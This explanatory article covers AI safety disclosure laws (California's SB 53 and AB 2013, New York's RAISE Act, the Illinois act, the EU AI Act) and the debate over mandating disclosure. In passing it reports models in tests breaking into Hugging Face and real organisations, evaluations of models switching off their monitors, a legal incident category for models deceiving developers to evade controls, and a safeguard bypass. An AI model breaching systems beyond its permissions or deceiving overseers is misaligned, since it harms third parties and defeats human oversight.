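# Mandatory and voluntary disclosure of safety information by AI developers, and the problem of information overload

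## What AI developers disclose, to whom, and under which rules

Only the company that trains an artificial intelligence model knows what data went into it, how it behaved in tests, what the company would do if it proved dangerous, and what has already gone wrong. Disclosure means sharing some of that information with someone outside the company. For years developers decided how much to share. California has required them to disclose part of it since January 2026, and New York and Illinois begin to do so in January 2027. Since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine model developers who neglect similar duties. People disagree about whether the law should require more, because a document helps outsiders only if one of them reads it and can tell which parts matter.

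Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires it and penalizes developers who withhold or falsify information. It is voluntary when no law requires it, even if the developer promised it in front of a head of government. Both kinds can be tiered, with different readers getting different levels of detail. For example, the public might see a summary, while a regulator receives a fuller account in confidence and an auditor works from the unredacted files.

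The information falls into four categories. Training information covers the data a model learned from and sometimes the computing power used to train it. Developers guard this closely, partly for commercial reasons and partly because other people hold the copyright in much of the data. If they publish any of it, they usually post a short summary on a website. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, in order to judge its risks. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. Developers report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its abilities, test results and safeguards. A shorter version is often called a model card, which is the older term. Some system cards are now more than a hundred pages long.

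Risk management is what the company plans to do about such results. It sets this out in a safety framework, a standing document that lists the risks it tests for, the results it would count as dangerous and the steps it would then take. A system card describes one model, whereas a framework covers all of a company's most capable models and may change only once a year or so. An incident report is a notice that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or a loss of control. In July 2026 the public learned of break-ins by AI models from the developers involved, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated test environments connected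 to the internet (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Developers disclose safety information to the public, to government bodies and to experts they select. The public includes customers, journalists, academics and competitors, and anything published for one of them is available to all. Government bodies can receive material that a company would not want competitors or attackers to see. Selected experts can get access to the models themselves. OpenAI, for example, gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Disclosure to a government can also be voluntary. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes voluntary agreements under which developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department,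 test models for national security risks.

### How voluntary practice grew

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every trained model should come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its measured performance, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. They were mostly worried about biased classifiers, such as software that recognises some faces better than others, and a page or two was enough to document those.

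Model documentation grew along with the models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about sixty pages and covered weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act on its own. The accompanying technical report left out the model's size, the computation used to train it and how the company assembled the training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

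Governments then began to secure voluntary commitments from developers. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that they would have their models tested before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They were to state at what point a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. The Seoul commitments were also an early case of tiered disclosure, since companies could withhold from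 the public details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and share them with trusted parties such as their home governments.

California's legislators built on these promises in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In the bill's opening findings, they wrote that the major developers already published frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

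### What the law now requires

New York and Illinois copied many clauses of that California bill, usually called SB 53, word for word. All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or started to. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, and the EU's AI Act both cover many more companies.

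| Law | Who must disclose | What, and to whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Public: safety framework, report with each model. Office of Emergency Services: incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
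| AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Public: summary of training data | Since 1 January 2026, before each release or substantial change | None in the statute itself |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also a statement of ownership | From 1 January 2027. Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
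| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but to the state's emergency agency; also a statement of ownership and a yearly outside audit, published with redactions | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028. Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| AI Act (European Union) | Providers of general-purpose models; more for models with "systemic risk" | Public: summary of training content. AI Office: technical documentation on request, serious incidents. Companies building on the model: documentation | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026. Incidents: "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

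California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The statute does not cover ordinary harms such as bad medical advice or biased hiring.

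A large developer's framework must address ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks that arise when the company uses its own models internally. The statute sets none of the thresholds, but it makes a company's failure to follow its own framework a violation in its own right. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

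With each new model, every frontier developer must issue a report of basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in a system card, so a voluntary document can satisfy a legal duty. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

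Other information goes only to the state. Companies often use a model in-house for a while before they release it, and no published report is due during that time. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

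- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

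Under this definition, a model that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone would probably be reportable only if it had also deceived its developer in the way the last clause describes. The public cannot obtain incident reports through public-records requests. Instead, from January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with aggregated, anonymized information about the incidents.

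SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that neglects its duties under the act faces no fine under that clause.

California's AB 2013, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. It has no size threshold and applies to systems released since the start of 2022, with a few exceptions, such as systems built for national security. The summary must cover, among other things, the data's sources and approximate size, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer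 collected it. The statute has no penalty clause, so lawyers expect enforcement through California's general unfair competition law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the statute in court.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that closely resembles SB 53.

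New York's rules differ from California's mostly in timing and supervision. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In New York, unlike in California, a developer needs the regulator's agreement to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The New York State Assembly gave the office power to add reporting requirements by rule. Large developers must also file a statement every two years that names their owners, and pay a share of the office's running costs.

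**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows no financial interest between auditor and developer except a fee that does not depend on the findings. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act also requires the risk summaries in each model report to be machine-readable, so that others can check a developer's claims more easily.

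Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists 2027 as the starting date for the ownership filing and the whistleblower rules, and 2028 for the framework and audit. The Illinois General Assembly set no separate starting date for the report on each new model, which suggests 2027. But a large developer's report has to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028. In practice, companies that already comply in California will have a framework.

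**The European Union.** The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must keep documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

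The act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

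That chapter asks for a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards, much like the American documents. The main difference is that a signatory sends both to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, and publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first one. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Unlike the American definition of an incident, the European one includes a serious cybersecurity breach in which nobody is hurt.

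### Enforcement and federal law in December 2026

The AI Office has so far requested information from model developers but fined none. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

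The summer's break-ins led to another round of questions. In Lisbon in November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Office still lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations of both companies may open in December or slip to January, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report relayed by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

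Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover a model that is still being tested, as the model in the Hugging Face case was. In a statement quoted by Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they take effect once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

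No federal statute in the United States overrides the state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules displace some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that neither is an act of Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could change this quickly.

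The federal bill most likely to limit state regulation of AI developers comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described in June, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. In exchange, it offered a federal version of the same duties. Developers would have had to publish frameworks, disclose risks before each release and undergo audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The sponsors' current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which SB 53 and its two successors cover. But on 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill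 that called for a federal floor, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, so the wording may shift again. Meanwhile, states are pursuing their own rules. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill he withdrew earlier in the year. It would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

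## The case for making disclosure mandatory

People who want the law to require disclosure often agree on little else about AI. They include a Democratic state senator, a scholar at a free-market think tank, academics who rate AI companies on their openness, and one of the companies those academics rate. Much of their reasoning appears in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024 after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know the technology best, so the state should draw on their expertise but also make them show enough of their work for others to check it. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

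Three weeks later Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, expanded SB 53 along these lines. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) explains that the bill would write companies' voluntary commitments into law, to "establish a level playing field" and make the whole industry more accountable. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and issue a system card with each model, and penalizing them for lying about whether they follow the framework.

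Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the academics who run the index called sharing the information that AI companies now keep private "an essential public good". Rishi Bommasani is a lead writer of both the index and the California report, so the two are not independent. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argued in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

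Between them, these people and their allies make five arguments. Each rests on its own premises, so one can fail while the others stand.

### Developers know more than outsiders

A developer sees how its model behaved in every test, including the ones that went badly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

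Companies that know more than everyone else about a risk sometimes keep quiet about it, and Bommasani and colleagues give tobacco and oil as examples. In the 1950s outside scientists linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the link. The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and when the government required a warning in 1966, they lobbied to keep it to a single line on the packet. The evidence came out only through lawsuits, which the four largest companies settled in 1998 at an estimated cost of at least $200 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

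Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. Their cases also show the limits of disclosure. Good evidence on smoking was public from the 1950s, but the industry cast doubt on it for years, so Bommasani and colleagues want independent experts to verify what companies publish. Their examples of regulation that worked are pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts. In all three, the government regulated the product as well as the information about it.

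The case for mandatory disclosure holds if developers know important things that outsiders could not learn by testing the models, and would otherwise withhold some of them. Even then, a duty to disclose covers only what a company has found out, and Bommasani and colleagues say that developers on their own do not fully understand the risks of their models.

### The harm falls on people who are not customers

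An externality is a harm that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have paid for the model or agreed to its terms. Few customers would pay extra for a careful account of the danger to strangers. A developer that publishes one bears the full cost and gets little of the benefit, so it will tend to publish less than the public needs. Bommasani and colleagues draw a contrast with seat belts: a driver can reduce their own risk by wearing one, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

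*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports signs that the market rewards disclosure too little. Companies differed so much in what they published that Stanford HAI attributed the differences to each company's own priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives. The index suggests that the major companies try to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is an inference from the rankings, since the researchers did not measure what customers would pay for.

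A customer who reads that a model could help someone make a pathogen may have no personal reason to stop using it. For disclosure to protect the people at risk, someone else has to act on it, perhaps a regulator, a court, an insurer or the company's own staff. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece from September or later in 2026, starts from a similar premise but calls for something much stronger, licensing. It argues that insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do after a catastrophe. It also objects to companies disclosing catastrophic risks and then selling shares before any public authority can stop a deployment.

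Members of Congress have made a different argument, based on the interests of users. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* quotes Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who said his disclosure bill would help users decide whether to trust a model. Users who learn of a flaw can switch to another model, so competition might give developers some reason to fix it. But in one of Beyer's own examples, a biased model leads to a rejected loan application, and the applicant does not choose which model the bank uses.

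### Only a common rule makes companies comparable

People need similar information about two developers to judge which is more careful. Anthropic argued that a legal baseline would let the public and policymakers tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. Bommasani and colleagues expect comparison to change companies' behaviour through a "race to the top". They argue that once companies publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls short will stand out and attract scrutiny. Beyer gave much the same reason for a federal disclosure duty in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*.

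Standardizing disclosure may not require a law. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, wants "some standardization" of system cards and model cards. He notes that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed a common way to score the risks of models, much as security researchers score software flaws. But a voluntary standard leaves out any company that declines to use it, and that company may be the one readers most want to check.

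A disclosure law also has to be specific. Because SB 53 leaves tests and thresholds to each company, two companies can both comply without reporting any comparable numbers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a similar problem in laws on training data, where the required disclosures fall short of the protections the laws imply. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the plan's main requirements, including comparable transparency reports, depend on prerequisites the plan doesn't state.

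Anthropic wants readers to be able to compare developers, but it opposes rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That objection is serious, but giving developers more freedom to choose their tests makes comparisons between their system cards less informative.

### A legal duty keeps companies to their pledges

Suppose two developers have both promised to publish full test results before every release. If one skips the work and ships two weeks earlier, it takes customers from the other. Both would prefer that the promise were kept, but neither wants to be the only one keeping it. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a member of the New York State Assembly, writes in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, "you face pressure to do the same". A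 penalty that applies to every developer makes skipping the work less tempting.

Anthropic wanted a law to ensure that developers' disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Google had already been late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned it about its public commitments. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4. These lapses, which Stanford HAI describes, show that companies do not always publish what people expect of them, but they do not show that competition was the reason. Governments still collect pledges. Six AI and chip companies signed another non-binding one at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to Common Dreams.

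SB 53 does more to keep companies publishing safety documents than to preserve the promises in them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. It adds that nothing in the act stops a company from announcing that it does almost nothing about the risks the act covers. But a company that backs out of a commitment must do so in public and give its reasons.

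The penalty also has to outweigh the advantage of breaking the rule. SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Bad publicity or the loss of a government contract might cost the company more. And the law has to cover a developer's main competitors, or they will still be free to withhold information that the developer must disclose.

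### Governments need evidence before they can write better rules

An international panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio has described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate early may write useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait for proof may be unprepared for a sudden leap in AI abilities. Mandatory disclosure is meant to help resolve this dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence for later policies. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to cost little, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also think it would help governments buy AI systems sensibly and direct scarce enforcement staff to the right companies.

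Anthropic wrote that disclosures could help policymakers "determine if further regulation is warranted". The disclosures might show that it isn't, so people who are wary of regulation can accept this argument too. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, supports a limited disclosure law partly because it gives the state data on risks as they emerge.

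Bailey offers an example of a government acting without good evidence. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models entirely. The government gave no official reason, but unnamed officials suggested that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Bailey, the same vulnerability existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. If this vulnerability was the reason, the government mistook an old problem for a new one. Published documents might have helped a little, but Bailey mainly recommends government access to models before release and more technical staff.

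The argument assumes that someone in government will read the evidence and that legislators will act on it. If legislators disagree mainly about how far to trust companies, or how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, more documents may not change their minds. The argument also assumes that later laws will remain possible, but a federal statute could adopt today's disclosure rules and bar states from adding to them.

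### Publishing and reporting in confidence

Of the five arguments, only the one about evidence for better rules holds even if nothing is published. Confidential reports may even provide better evidence, because companies can include more in them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research group LawAI, recommends reporting rules that help governments build expertise in handling such information.

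The comparability argument requires public disclosure, at least if customers, journalists and prospective employees are to reward the better companies. A regulator could hold a company to its pledges in private, but outsiders and staff are more likely to notice a broken promise if they know what the company promised. The arguments that developers know more than others about their systems and that those systems could harm strangers support disclosure to whoever can act on the information, which could be the public or a regulator.

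Bommasani and colleagues usually prefer disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harms and governments have limited resources. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier AI development* adds a scientific reason, proposing that developers share their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, so that outside researchers can find mistakes in them. But Bommasani and colleagues would let companies give sensitive commercial information to the government alone and allow confidential incident reports. Wiener divided SB 53 roughly this way, with developers publishing their frameworks and sending incident reports to the state.

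If only the government sees the information, the public cannot judge what the government does with it. Under an executive order of June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency is drawing up a scheme for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House says it will keep the scheme secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review models before release, but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. She points to export controls, under which officials have long published limits on properties such as encryption strength while keeping their assessment methods classified.

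### What developers stand to gain

A developer that already publishes a framework and system cards gains when its rivals must do the same, because they can no longer get ahead by skipping the work. Anthropic noted in 2025 that its proposal resembled its own policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Supporting one law can also help a company avoid others. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a federal bill that Anthropic has since drafted would require regular outside reviews but override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

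A company can benefit from a rule and still be right to support it. Its support is fairly good evidence that the duties are affordable, but much weaker evidence that they are sufficient. Anthropic's 2025 proposal exempted small developers, so it does not look like an attempt to burden newcomers. But its list of required disclosures left out training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society, all areas where Stanford HAI found the whole industry opaque.

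## The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

Few opponents of disclosure laws object to disclosure itself. They expect companies to publish what customers find useful, and they think legal requirements produce worse documents and impose costs that are hardest for small firms to bear. Many would still accept a narrow mandate.

Axios' *Little tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was pitching policymakers around the country that April on a short fact sheet for AI models. Matt Perault set out the idea for a16z in *AI Model Facts*. He thinks a required disclosure should be constitutional, useful to the people who use the product and cheap enough for a startup, and that most proposed mandates fail on all three counts. His fact sheet would give a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports,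 where the company is headquartered and links to the terms of service. For example, a user who knew that a model's training data ended in April 2025 would know not to ask it who won the NBA Finals that June.

Only developers of base models would have to publish the label. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't know how that model was trained, so requiring it to describe the training would produce wrong answers. System cards and safety frameworks would stay voluntary. Perault hopes companies would compete to publish the most helpful ones, much as search and social media companies came to issue reports on how they moderate content and hand data to governments.

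a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to require a similar label nationally, with an exemption for less powerful models. The list now includes intended uses and the kinds of input and output a model supports, which brings it close to the basic facts that SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to disclose (Mayer Brown, 2025). The main disagreement is over what SB 53 adds for large developers, which is a safety framework and risk assessments with their results. a16z's label would not show whether a model is dangerous. It is meant for people choosing a product and offers very little to others whom the product might harm.

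Elon Musk's xAI takes a harder line, claiming in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) a constitutional right to say nothing about how it trains its models. It accepts that governments may require companies to correct misleading advertisements, and perhaps to print health and safety warnings. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, said in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that one could "plausibly say" the company wants no disclosure requirements for AI at all. That is an opponent's reading, but little in xAI's reasoning is specific to training data, so it could apply to other disclosures too.

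### Fixed costs and small firms

Any company that must disclose safety information has to collect the facts, check them and have a lawyer approve the text, whatever its size. If this costs $1 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and a startup with $5 million would spend 20%. Perault adds that startups may have no general counsel or compliance team, so the work falls on people who would otherwise be building the product. He argues that this makes the market more concentrated over time. Different rules in different states multiply the work. Engine, a startup advocacy group, makes the same complaint in *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* and favours a single federal standard that overrides state laws.

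Perault gives no estimate of the cost, and the objection applies to some laws much more than others. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties, and few startups can afford to train a model large enough to trigger the lighter ones. Even before New York adopted California's revenue threshold, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) concluded that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was designed to apply to small developers.

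AB 2013, by contrast, has no size threshold. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use, including by fine-tuning. A five-person company that retrains an open model and offers it to Californians must address the same twelve topics as OpenAI. The startups have a good case here, but a revenue threshold would meet their objection without making disclosure voluntary.

### Tests that are not ready to become law

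Researchers are still working out how to test AI models. If a statute names a test, developers must keep running it even after researchers find that it measures the wrong thing, and readers may assume the score is meaningful because the law requires it. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards for this reason, even as it asked for a disclosure law.

Perault would require benchmark results only once a benchmark is so well established that nobody disputes it and a startup can easily run it. Axios noted that a16z did not say who should set the standards. A benchmark may also take so long to become generally accepted that every new model passes it by then. a16z's later list for Congress leaves benchmarks out.

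The science of AI safety testing is still young, which is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to each developer. Companies can still report their results, provided they explain how they ran each test and how much they trust the result.

### Lawyers and the legal minimum

An engineer writing a voluntary system card can report a puzzling result or speculate about its cause. If the law penalizes false or incomplete statements, the company's lawyers have reason to cut such passages. They will prefer a text that covers only the items the law requires.

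AB 2013 is an early example. A law-firm guide on Mondaq advises companies to "build a legally defensible IP position" before they disclose anything, and to prepare public versions of their records that reveal as little as possible. When the law took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a summary that addressed all twelve topics without naming a single dataset. They listed broad categories, such as public web data, partner data, user data and synthetic data. On copyright, OpenAI said only that its datasets include data that "may be protected" as well as data in the public domain. This legal minimum could become an industry norm. Another legal analysis on Mondaq observed that many developers seemed to have been waiting for the largest companies to go first, and would probably model their own summaries on these two.

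SB 53 creates a similar incentive to promise less, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. The statute's good-faith exception covers statements about risk, but not broken commitments.

None of this shows that candour has fallen. In 2023, when no law required it to, OpenAI refused to describe how it assembled GPT-4's training data. The 2026 summaries are thin, but they added a few facts. Anthropic said that it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler. OpenAI said that it began collecting data around 2018, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Showing that a mandate reduces candour would require an example of a company that said more before the law than after it.

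### Trade secrets

xAI says its unique combination of training data is what makes its models stand out. Finding a good combination takes expensive experiments, and a rival that learned the answer could skip them. If everyone can copy, nobody has much reason to pay for the experiments in the first place. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its latest filing, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

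AB 2013 probably does not require anything so revealing. California's lawyers say xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to a list of ingredients, which tells a shopper what is in the food without giving the recipe. But the statute does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so a company cannot be sure that a vague one will satisfy the state.

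Lawyers also warn that a company that admits to training on copyrighted data invites lawsuits and weakens its defence, since the copyright owners can argue that it acted knowingly. This harms the company but hardly the public, because an author whose book the company used without permission may have no other way to find out.

The trade-secret objection is weaker for safety information. A competitor learns little about building a better model from reading that someone else's model failed a test. SB 53 also protects trade secrets by letting companies redact them and, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes, by keeping incident reports confidential. The drawback of redaction is that the company makes the first decision about what to black out, and most readers cannot check it.

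### When the government may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply when a law compels speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive it.
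- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which in the narrowest definition only proposes a transaction. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The Zauderer test, the most lenient, applies to some required commercial disclosures. The information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and the duty must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

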